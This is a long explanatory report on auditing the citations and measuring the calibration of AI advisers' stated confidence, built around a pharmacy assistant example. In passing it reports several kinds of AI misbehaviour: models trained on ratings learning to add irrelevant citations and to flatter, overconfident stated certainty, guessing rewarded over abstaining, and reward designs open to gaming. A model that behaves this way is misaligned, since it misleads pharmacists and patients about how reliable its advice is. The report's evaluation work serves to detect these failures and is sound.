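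Surveys give higher figures. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The two figures are compatible, since someone who opens one link per hundred answers can truthfully say that they click.

A pharmacist making a decision about a patient has more reason to check sources than someone looking for a recipe. But people seem to check little even when that is their task. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%, and about 22% hovered over a reference to preview it. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with poor references. The sample was tiny, and the students had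 nothing at stake.

Moving the links probably won't help much. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared sources shown in a hover box, a collapsible list, a footer and a sidebar, and participants opened the full text less than once per round with each one. A deployer would do better to assume that nobody will click and print the sentence containing the dose limit beside the answer. No study here has tested whether pharmacists would read it.

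### Whether irrelevant citations persuade

Links can influence people who never open them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a website where people asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI search models, and voted for the one they preferred. Across more than 12,000 votes, answers with more citations tended to win.

They then checked whether the citations in about 800 conversations supported their claims, and estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning votes. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect.

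This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. People can also vote for an answer without trusting it or deciding to act on it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were in a situation closer to the pharmacist's, and they resisted wrong advice far less often when a citation seemed to support it. But a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

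The voting result gives suppliers a bad incentive. A company that tunes its adviser on users' ratings could end up training it to add citations whether or not they support anything, much as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. A purchasing contract should therefore set a target for citations that support their claims, not for the number of citations.

### What an auditor should sample

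An auditor should draw answers from the adviser's real logs, because a supplier's demonstration questions will probably be easy. The sample should include extra wrong answers, since a purely random one would contain few of them and a convincing citation does most harm when the answer is wrong. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) offers a good model. The study sampled 96 answers about cancer patients' records, 16 right and 16 wrong at each of three difficulty levels. Reviewers saw the cited passages highlighted, with the retrieved but uncited documents listed separately, and judged whether the citations supported each answer independently of whether it was correct.

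A sample like this needs reweighting to give an overall rate. Suppose it contains equal numbers of claims from right and wrong answers, and citations support 80% of the claims in right answers and 50% in wrong ones. The unweighted rate is 65%. If 90% of the claims in daily use come from right answers, the overall rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%.

About 100 claims are enough to estimate a rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points. They should come from many answers, because claims in the same answer tend to share the same faults. The auditor should also ask some questions several times, since the sources an adviser cites can change from run to run (*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, 2026). Web pages change too, so the auditor should save a copy of each cited page on the day of the answer.

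Two people should rate each claim separately as having full, partial or no support, and then settle their disagreements. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* used this method. For thousands of claims, the auditor will need a program, and must measure its errors on a sample that people have also rated. HallOumi, the program in Agnoli and colleagues' audit, disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those it had missed support that the coders found. A standard correction for such errors is:

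true share = (reported share + s − 1) ÷ (r + s − 1)

Here r is the share of supported claims that the program labels as supported, and s is the share of unsupported claims that it labels as unsupported. If r is 80%, s is 95% and the program labels 50% of all claims as supported, the true share of supported claims is 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 60%.

### What failure looks like

*When fluency outpaces provenance* proposes three questions about a health citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their news study lists other faults, including false statements about where information came from. The table applies these ideas to the pharmacy assistant and adds two more faults, missing citations and unused sources.

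| Failure | What the pharmacist might see | How the auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | A link to an NHS page that was never there | Open the link and search for the title |
| It covers the topic but not the claim | A page about amlodipine that never mentions simvastatin | Look for the exact sentence that supports the claim |
| It supports only part of the claim | A quote that confirms the interaction but not the 20 mg limit | Check every number and condition separately |
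| The claim has no citation | "Restart at 40 mg", with no link | List the claims before looking at the citations |
| The source doesn't suit the patient | Withdrawn guidance, or a dose for a different age group | Check the date, country and patient group |
| The answer misstates its origin | "According to NHS guidance", when the software retrieved none | Compare the wording with the retrieval log |
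| The model didn't use the source | The correct limit, with a correct link | Alter the document in a test copy and ask again |

An average across these rows would hide the difference between a missing citation for how an enzyme works and an unsupported dose, which can injure someone. The hospital could accept 90% support for background statements but require a supporting passage for every dose, every "safe to combine" and every instruction to stop or restart a medicine. Software can enforce part of that rule by withholding any dose that doesn't appear in the retrieved text and referring the question to the duty pharmacist.

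## Measuring whether stated confidence is calibrated

Checking the 95% confidence shown beside the pharmacy assistant's advice requires a large batch of graded answers, and buyers will often have to run that test themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models and found calibration results in none of them.

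### Running the test

The tester first needs questions like those users ask, in the same proportions. For the pharmacy, that means a random sample of questions from the assistant's logs. Including extra wrong answers, which is useful in an audit of citations, would make the assistant look more overconfident than it is.

Next, the tester settles on one wording for asking the model its confidence, which should be the wording the product will use. The scale also matters. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and the three it used most made up 78–92% of its answers. On a scale of 0 to 20, every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. The pharmacy's software could ask for a number out of 20 and display 19 as 95%.

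Then people grade the answers without seeing the stated confidence, using a rule they wrote beforehand. The rule has to cover borderline cases, such as an answer that says "Yes", simvastatin can be taken with amlodipine, but omits the dose limit. A model can grade the answers instead if the tester measures its errors against human grades and corrects for them, as with a program that checks citations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the margin of error must then account for the limited size of both the sample the model graded and the sample people also graded.

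Finally, the tester groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. If the model states only a few different confidence levels, each can be its own group. Otherwise, testers commonly use ten ranges of equal width.

### Three measures on 200 answers

Suppose the pharmacy's test produces these invented results.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
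|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 90 | 75% | 20 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
| All | 200 | 140 | 70% | |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.16. A perfectly calibrated adviser would score 0. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so it helps to also report average confidence minus overall accuracy, which here is 86% − 70% = 16 points of overconfidence. The two figures match because the adviser is overconfident in every group. If it were overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others, this difference could be zero while the ECE was large.

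The Brier score works on single answers and needs no groups:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

A right answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total, but a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The 200 answers add up to 46.1, of which 27.1 comes from the 30 wrong answers at 95%. The average is 46.1/200 = 0.2305. Lower is better, and an adviser that gave 50% confidence every time would get 0.25.

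The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers have a confidence above it. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

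Pairing each of the 140 right answers with each of the 60 wrong ones gives 8,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,225 pairs, and the two are tied in 3,450. Counting each tie as half, the area under the ROC curve is (3,225 + 1,725) ÷ 8,400, or about 0.59. Perfect separation would give 1 and guessing would give 0.5, so this adviser's confidence does little to show which answers to doubt. A pharmacist who checked only the answers below 95% would miss half of the errors.

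### An adviser that says 70% to everything

A second adviser could give the same 200 answers and mark every one 70%. Since 70% of them are right, it would be perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score would be better than the first adviser's. But its confidence ratings wouldn't help the pharmacist decide which answers to check first.

| Adviser | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 95%, 80% or 60% | 0.16 | 0.2305 | 0.59 |
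| States 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| States 75%, 70% or 50% | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.59 |

The last row shows the first adviser with each confidence level corrected to its measured accuracy. It has the best Brier score because it is calibrated and also separates right answers from wrong ones a little. This discrimination improves the score by only 0.0075 from the constant adviser's 0.21, while the first adviser's original overconfidence worsened its score by 0.028.

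Real models can have a milder form of the constant adviser's problem. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn that ECE can be deceptively low when a model's confidence clusters near its average accuracy, so they show a calibration plot beside every ECE figure. A buyer should likewise ask for the table of groups alongside the ECE.

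The order of the confidence figures matters a great deal to a pharmacist deciding what to check, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration because it measures only that order. Poor ordering is also harder to fix than poor calibration. A deployer can change 95% to 75% with a lookup table, but no relabelling of the three levels will show which of those 120 answers are wrong. The corrected levels also need testing on new answers, because here they come from the same 200 answers they fit so well.

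### Words, timing and long answers

Testers have to convert phrases such as "very likely" into numbers before they can calculate these measures. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its numbers from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 such expressions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) trains a program to do the conversion and checks it against human ratings. The result depends partly on the conversion. If one tester counts "likely" as 70% and another as 80%, their gaps for the same answers will differ by ten points.

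A model's confidence before answering estimates whether it will solve the question, while its confidence afterwards estimates whether that particular answer is right (*CALIBER*, 2026). *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two and found the later estimate better on nearly every measure, though usually by a modest amount. The pharmacy should display the later estimate. The earlier one could still help send hard questions straight to the duty pharmacist.

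A single confidence percentage is ambiguous for a long answer, because some of the answer's claims may be right and others wrong. One solution is to split the answer into claims and test the confidence in each. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) does this for biographies, checking every claim against Wikipedia.

Claim-level results can make an adviser look better than it is if the tester pools claims from many answers. The model may be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, which raises the pooled AUROC but doesn't help anyone find the wrong sentence in an answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured this on more than 50 models, using tasks such as matrix multiplication where software can compute the correct value of every item. Within single answers,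 many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, which is close to guessing. The same distinction applies to medical advice. A hospital could avoid the problem by attaching the percentage to one checkable statement about whether the patient may take both drugs, and at what dose.

### Stated confidence or token probability

Findings differ on whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the result can depend on the measurement method.

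Kim and Kang put four sets of questions to five open models, giving 20 combinations with roughly 700 to 1,200 answers each. The prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. They then measured the guess's token probability, averaged over its tokens, changing only the text before the guess and keeping the guess, the stated probability and the grade fixed. That text was little more than the question in one condition and the full prompt that had produced the guess in another.

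| Signal (average of 20 combinations) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

By AUROC, stated confidence does better than token probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt, even though the answers are the same. The AUROC difference between the two signals averaged 0.145 with the bare question, and changing the text shifted it by 0.189 on average. For ECE, the average difference with the bare question was 0.304 and the average shift was 0.287. On each measure, the better signal clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

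The ECE averages in the table barely change because ECE rose in some combinations and fell in others. With the bare question, the average token probability was 0.149, usually well below the model's accuracy. With the original prompt, it was 0.732 and above accuracy in every combination. Whether the higher probability improved calibration depended on how often the model was right.

Most of the AUROC shift came from the instruction to give only a short guess. When Kim and Kang started from a prompt that already contained that instruction, moving to the original prompt shifted the difference by only 0.113 for ECE and 0.050 for AUROC, and which signal was better never clearly changed. The main result therefore depends on using a bare question, which a deployed adviser with a system prompt will rarely receive. The result is still a good reason to distrust published comparisons that don't give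 the full prompt.

Other choices had less consistent effects. A stricter grading rule changed the ECE difference by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. Using another formula for calibration error changed it by at most 0.027 on average. When the models chose from lettered options, the ECE shift was small for four of the five.

Kim and Kang mainly tested small models giving short English answers without reasoning first. The shift also appeared in four larger models, but they did not test closed ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes a further complication when models reason first. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, the token "C" becomes highly probable whether or not that answer is right.

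Kim and Kang fitted a correction to the token probabilities from one prompt and applied it to those from the other. In all 20 combinations, it did worse than a correction fitted to the prompt it was applied to. They didn't test this for stated confidence, but a hospital that has learned to read 95% as 75% under prompt 7 should test again before relying on that correction under prompt 8.

They also gave the models answers to rate. On average, the models' confidence in a correct answer was only 5.6 points higher than in a plausible wrong one, and in 68% of pairs it was the same or lower. On trivia questions, writing a correct answer in a different accepted form could change the confidence by more than 5.6 points. A pharmacist who types in a colleague's answer and asks the assistant how sure it is that the answer is correct will therefore learn little.

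Kim and Kang end with a checklist for reporting such comparisons. Adapted to the pharmacy's test of stated confidence, it might look like this.

| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and prompt | Qwen3-14B, 4-bit, most probable token; prompt 7 in full |
| Request for confidence | A whole number from 0 to 20, after the answer |
| Questions | 200 drawn at random from the November log |
| Grading rule | Wrong if it omits a dose limit; two pharmacists, who can't see the confidence |
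| Results | Table of groups, ECE, Brier score and AUROC, with 95% intervals |

If the hospital used token probabilities instead, it would also have to record the exact text before the answer and how the software combined the probabilities of several tokens.

### How the test can mislead

In a small group of answers, a gap between stated confidence and accuracy can arise by chance. Half of the 30 answers given at 60% confidence were right, but the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds, so this group gives no real evidence of overconfidence. The 120 answers given at 95% confidence do suggest overconfidence, because their true accuracy is probably between 67% and 82%.

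Chance also inflates ECE, because ECE adds up gaps regardless of direction, so random gaps above and below don't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated adviser gives 20 answers at 80%, its measured accuracy will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average. Using fewer, larger groups reduces this error but can hide real differences within each group. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of groups grows with sample size.

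Grading mistakes do a different kind of damage. Random ones pull AUROC towards 0.5, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives by how much:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

Here p is the share of grades that are wrong, and the formula holds when the test has about as many right answers as wrong ones. If p is 10%, a true value of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Grading mistakes that aren't random can raise or lower the figure. For example, a grader who tends to accept confident answers will make confidence look more informative than it is.

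A model that is overconfident on hard questions can be underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years, then calculated the true chance from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. A hospital that tests its assistant on textbook interactions, such as simvastatin with clarithromycin, may conclude that the assistant is underconfident, then find that it is far too confident on rare combinations.

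The test also doesn't cover answers the tester leaves out. Michael and colleagues, for example, excluded 54 replies in which a model wrote something like "maybe" instead of a usable answer. The pharmacy should at least report how many replies had no confidence figure and how many referred the question to the duty pharmacist.

An overall calibration figure can also hide a group of patients for whom the stated confidence is wrong. Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions about medicines, states 80% confidence in each answer, and gets 80 right. If 54 of the 60 answers about adults are right and 26 of the 40 about children are right, its accuracy is 90% for adults and 65% for children. The adviser looks perfectly calibrated overall but is overconfident by 15 percentage points on children's medicines. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) makes the same point with a model that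 is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such pockets in 48 model-dataset pairs. In 18 of them, calibration error in the worst pocket exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06, and that pocket held 41% of the test questions on average. The pockets didn't always match the dataset's own categories. The models hadn't had the later training that chat products get, so the rates may differ for an adviser.

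The stricter standard is multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a chosen list, even where groups overlap. According to *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), if medicine is on that list, users could trust the stated confidence on average across medical questions. The pharmacy would need a finer list, perhaps children, pregnant patients, people with kidney disease and recently approved drugs. It could then report the ECE of the worst group, which *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calls MaxECE. Two hundred answers are too few to test that many groups. The hospital should choose the groups before it sees the results and collect enough answers for each, because the more small groups it inspects, the more likely one is to look bad by chance.

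## How well calibrated stated confidence is, and what improves it

Researchers nearly always find that models' stated confidence is too high, but how much too high depends heavily on the questions. Some models' stated confidence is within a few percentage points of their accuracy on trivia. When questions are at the limit of their ability, models often state high confidence in answers that are mostly wrong.

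### Results for leading models

Developers rarely publish calibration results, so the best public figures for leading models come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of academic subjects. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and the calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy (Scale AI, 2025). This measure gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. Kris Yotam's wiki page on the benchmark gives these figures from February 2026 and credits them to Scale AI.

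| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |

Average overconfidence can't exceed this error, so Opus 4.6's stated confidence averaged at most about 80%, while it got 34% of the questions right. All four models now have successors.

A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. In August 2025, Scale AI's leaderboard listed 33 results, with calibration errors from 34 to 89 points. Two models with almost the same accuracy, 21.6% and 20.3%, had errors of 72 and 34 points respectively.

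These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday advice. The organisers only considered questions that several leading models had failed, which favours questions on which models are confidently wrong. According to the wiki page, the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to one of those questions is marked wrong and so counts as overconfident. On ordinary trivia, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of only 0.12 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

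There is less evidence on models that read images, which matters if staff can send the assistant a photo of a medicine box. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, found that two early ones, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, were overconfident about difficult photographs. About 14% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam need a diagram or figure, but the leaderboard gives each model one calibration error across all questions, so it can't show whether images make overconfidence worse.

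### Numbers, words and token probabilities

A reply can also express confidence in words such as "probably". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use such phrases consistently. They gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. They then sampled more answers to each question, and a second model judged how many of these contradicted each original sentence. Sentences with fewer contradictions were assigned higher confidence. To find how much confidence a phrase such as "I think" carried for a given model and task, they averaged the confidence of all sentences containing it.

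For GPT-5, these levels were off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same task, and by 26 points on a different task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 8 and 12 points. The models also mostly just separated hedged sentences from plain ones. Qwen3-32B ranked its phrases similarly from task to task, with a correlation of 0.88, but the correlation fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. A hospital therefore can't rely on a fixed table that converts "probably" to 70% for every kind of question.

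An earlier study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable to verbal expressions of confidence. It tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with subjects ranging from maths to law. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, an answer, a numerical uncertainty score and hedged wording, and another model converted the wording into a second score. On average, scores based on the wording did roughly 10% better on both ECE and AUROC than the models' own numerical scores and their token probabilities.

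Part of that advantage may come from the judging model. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge tended to rate such replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, so the judge's response to bad formatting made its ratings look better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tao and colleagues checked the judge only on a small scale. Their result supports having a second model read the whole reply, but it doesn't overturn Liu and Cohan's finding that single phrases are unstable.

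In the 80-model study, compression usually changed the results by less than 5%, which is mildly reassuring about the pharmacy's compressed Qwen3-14B. Models separated right answers from wrong ones better in maths, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology, with AUROC over 10% higher in the first group.

Models and readers may take the same word to mean different probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities than people do to expressions of likelihood, whether the wording is positive or negative.

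Work on stated confidence goes back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), which trained GPT-3 to state how likely its answers were to be right. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five.

### Why AI forecasts do better

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, which seems hard to reconcile with these results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this in July 2026, using a benchmark that compares AI with people who have an exceptional forecasting record. Forecasting contests make similar comparisons. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran one in early 2026 in which 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions, such as whether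 OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as a human benchmark.

A forecasting bot is asked about one event with a deadline, replies with a probability, and is scored on that probability. In an ordinary chat, the confidence figure applies to several paragraphs that may contain a dozen claims, and nobody scores it.

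A 2025 Metaculus survey of forecasting-bot makers identified two best practices: reviewing the bot's reasoning on past questions to improve its prompts, and combining multiple forecasts. If three runs give 95%, 70% and 60%, the average of 75% is usually safer than relying on the first run. A later Metaculus survey found that the set-up around the model mattered much more than which leading model a bot maker used.

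The ForecastBench result may be less impressive than it looks, because some questions come with a market price that forecasters can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined these market questions in ForecastBench, which had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. An AI system and the median of the human superforecasters came closest.

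A hospital that attaches the confidence figure to one checkable statement could still use the method by repeating the question and averaging the replies. Scoring would be harder than in forecasting, where the outcome eventually becomes known, because someone would have to check each piece of drug advice.

### What happens inside the model

A model may be overconfident because it has no usable information about its own errors, or because it has that information but its text doesn't reflect it. Two studies from March 2026 support the second explanation, at least in part.

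As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a "direction" in these activations, a weighted sum that rises and falls with some property. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for two directions in small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

To find the direction that tracks accuracy, the researchers had each model answer the same questions 50 times, then fitted a weighted sum of its internal activations to predict how often it would be right. In one Qwen model, this sum had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. To find the direction that tracks stated confidence, they asked the model how confident it was that it could solve a problem and fitted a second weighted sum to predict its reply. The two directions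 were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the model. If the directions were the same, stated confidence would follow accuracy closely.

A similar comparison gave a worse result when one prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. The similarity fell as low as −0.63, whereas it reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". The name is slightly misleading, because the prompt asked for the confidence first and they measured the similarity before the model had written anything. The result therefore concerns asking for both at once, and it doesn't show that writing out a reasoning trace harms calibration.

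Kumaran and colleagues studied when a model computes its confidence. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. They copied the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The same swap one token later had no such effect.

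They also stopped the position that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer, and the rating changed about 10% of the time, the same as in a control test. When they cut that position off from the line break after the answer instead, the rating changed about 21% of the time. This suggests that the model evaluates an answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it when a user asks.

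The stored signal is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probability explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was no better than average token probability at identifying errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Miao and Ungar found stated confidence almost unrelated to the accuracy signal, while Kumaran and colleagues found that it reflected a real assessment of the answer. Differences in timing and model size may explain this. Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances before solving the problem, while Gemma 3 27B, which is over three times their size, rated an answer it had already given. Stated confidence probably carries some information about whether an answer is right, but leaves out much of what the activations contain.

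### Three proposed causes

#### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, it earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Developers who want high scores therefore end up with models that guess.

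Recent models show this pattern. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how well models avoid giving wrong answers when they could decline. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when asked to answer factual questions from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

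This explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why the model then states 95% confidence, because a benchmark that ignores stated confidence gives the same score whether the model states 95% or 40%.

#### Raters who dislike hedging

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of the models' replies. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) examined datasets of such ratings and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. A model trained on these ratings would learn to sound sure.

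Miao and Ungar's figures are consistent with this. Before any intervention, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B stated 87.8% confidence on average, while the base version, which hasn't had this later training, averaged 52% or less on every question set. But Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3 models before and after such training and found that both calibration and discrimination improved at every size. Later training combines several methods, and neither comparison isolates the effect of the raters' preferences. The ratings are biased, but how much that bias contributes to overconfidence is uncertain.

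#### Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards

Developers train reasoning models on problems with known answers and reward correct answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this should cause overconfidence. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a training problem 70% of the time. Its average reward is highest when it gives that answer every time, so training concentrates probability on that one answer. On a similar new problem, the model may be just as certain of a wrong answer.

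When Qwen3-8B was trained this way, its average confidence on competition maths rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme result with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained the model on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. After training, it got 63.0% of the questions right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that always stated 100% confidence would get the same figures if it had the same accuracy. On six other question sets, training hardly changed the model's accuracy but raised its ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

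*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence on the other side. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia, for example, a Qwen2.5 model trained to reason had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary chat version, although their accuracy was almost the same. Tao and colleagues also found reasoning models less prone to extreme overconfidence.

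These findings can be reconciled. Damani and colleagues provide the better test of what right-or-wrong rewards do, because they changed the reward and kept the starting model the same, while Yoon and colleagues compared finished models that differed in several ways. The Qwen2.5 model in the trivia example learned by imitating another model's reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning.

Yoon and colleagues also found that the benefit came from what a model writes while reasoning. Calibration improved as the trace grew longer, and got worse when they removed passages in which the model explored alternatives or corrected itself. Right-or-wrong rewards probably do raise confidence, while a trace that considers other answers brings it closer to the model's actual accuracy. Which effect is stronger depends on the model, so a buyer can't assume that a reasoning model is better calibrated.

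### Remedies and their costs

#### Correcting the number with graded answers

The easiest remedy is the lookup table that replaces each stated confidence level with its measured accuracy. It takes a few hundred graded answers and works even with a closed model, but it can't make stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A deployer can convert verbal expressions of confidence to numbers in the same way. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of mapping "I am not very sure" to 0.3.

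The correction may not work on a different subject. In Liu and Cohan's figures, the error in the confidence GPT-5 expressed in words more than doubled when the task changed. A correction fitted to questions about adults' medicines may therefore fail on questions about children's.

A more elaborate version trains a second model to predict whether an answer is right, given the question and the answer. This can also improve discrimination, but Damani and colleagues found that it transferred poorly. Their second model, trained on maths, had an ECE of 0.10 on maths and 0.33 on other subjects.

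#### Comparing repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question ten times and count how often the most common answer appears. If eight of ten replies say that the patient may take both drugs, the confidence is 80%. The pharmacy's software always picks the most probable token, which would make the ten replies nearly identical, so the hospital would first have to add some randomness to the selection.

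Asking the question ten times and comparing the replies takes about ten times as much computing as asking once. But it needs no graded answers, so there is no fitted correction to go out of date when the subject changes. However, agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, if the drug database lacks the simvastatin limit, all ten replies may wrongly be "Yes".

Damani and colleagues found that weighting each reply's vote by its stated confidence picked the right answer more often than a simple majority vote did. Averaging several confidence ratings for the same answer helped only modestly.

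*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to avoid repeated sampling by training Gemma 3 4B to state the agreement rate in a single reply. The preregistered method failed and worked only after a later change. Models of this size are a difficult starting point because over 90% of their confidence ratings are close to the maximum when the prompt simply asks for a percentage.

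#### Training the model with a scoring rule

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it also depends on stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

The subtracted term is the Brier score of the answer. A right answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.9975, a wrong one at 95% scores −0.9025, and a wrong one at 20% scores −0.04.

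If the reward included only the Brier score, a model could get a perfect result by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. The first term prevents this. When an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². The average reward is 0.81 for an answer with a 90% chance of being right and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

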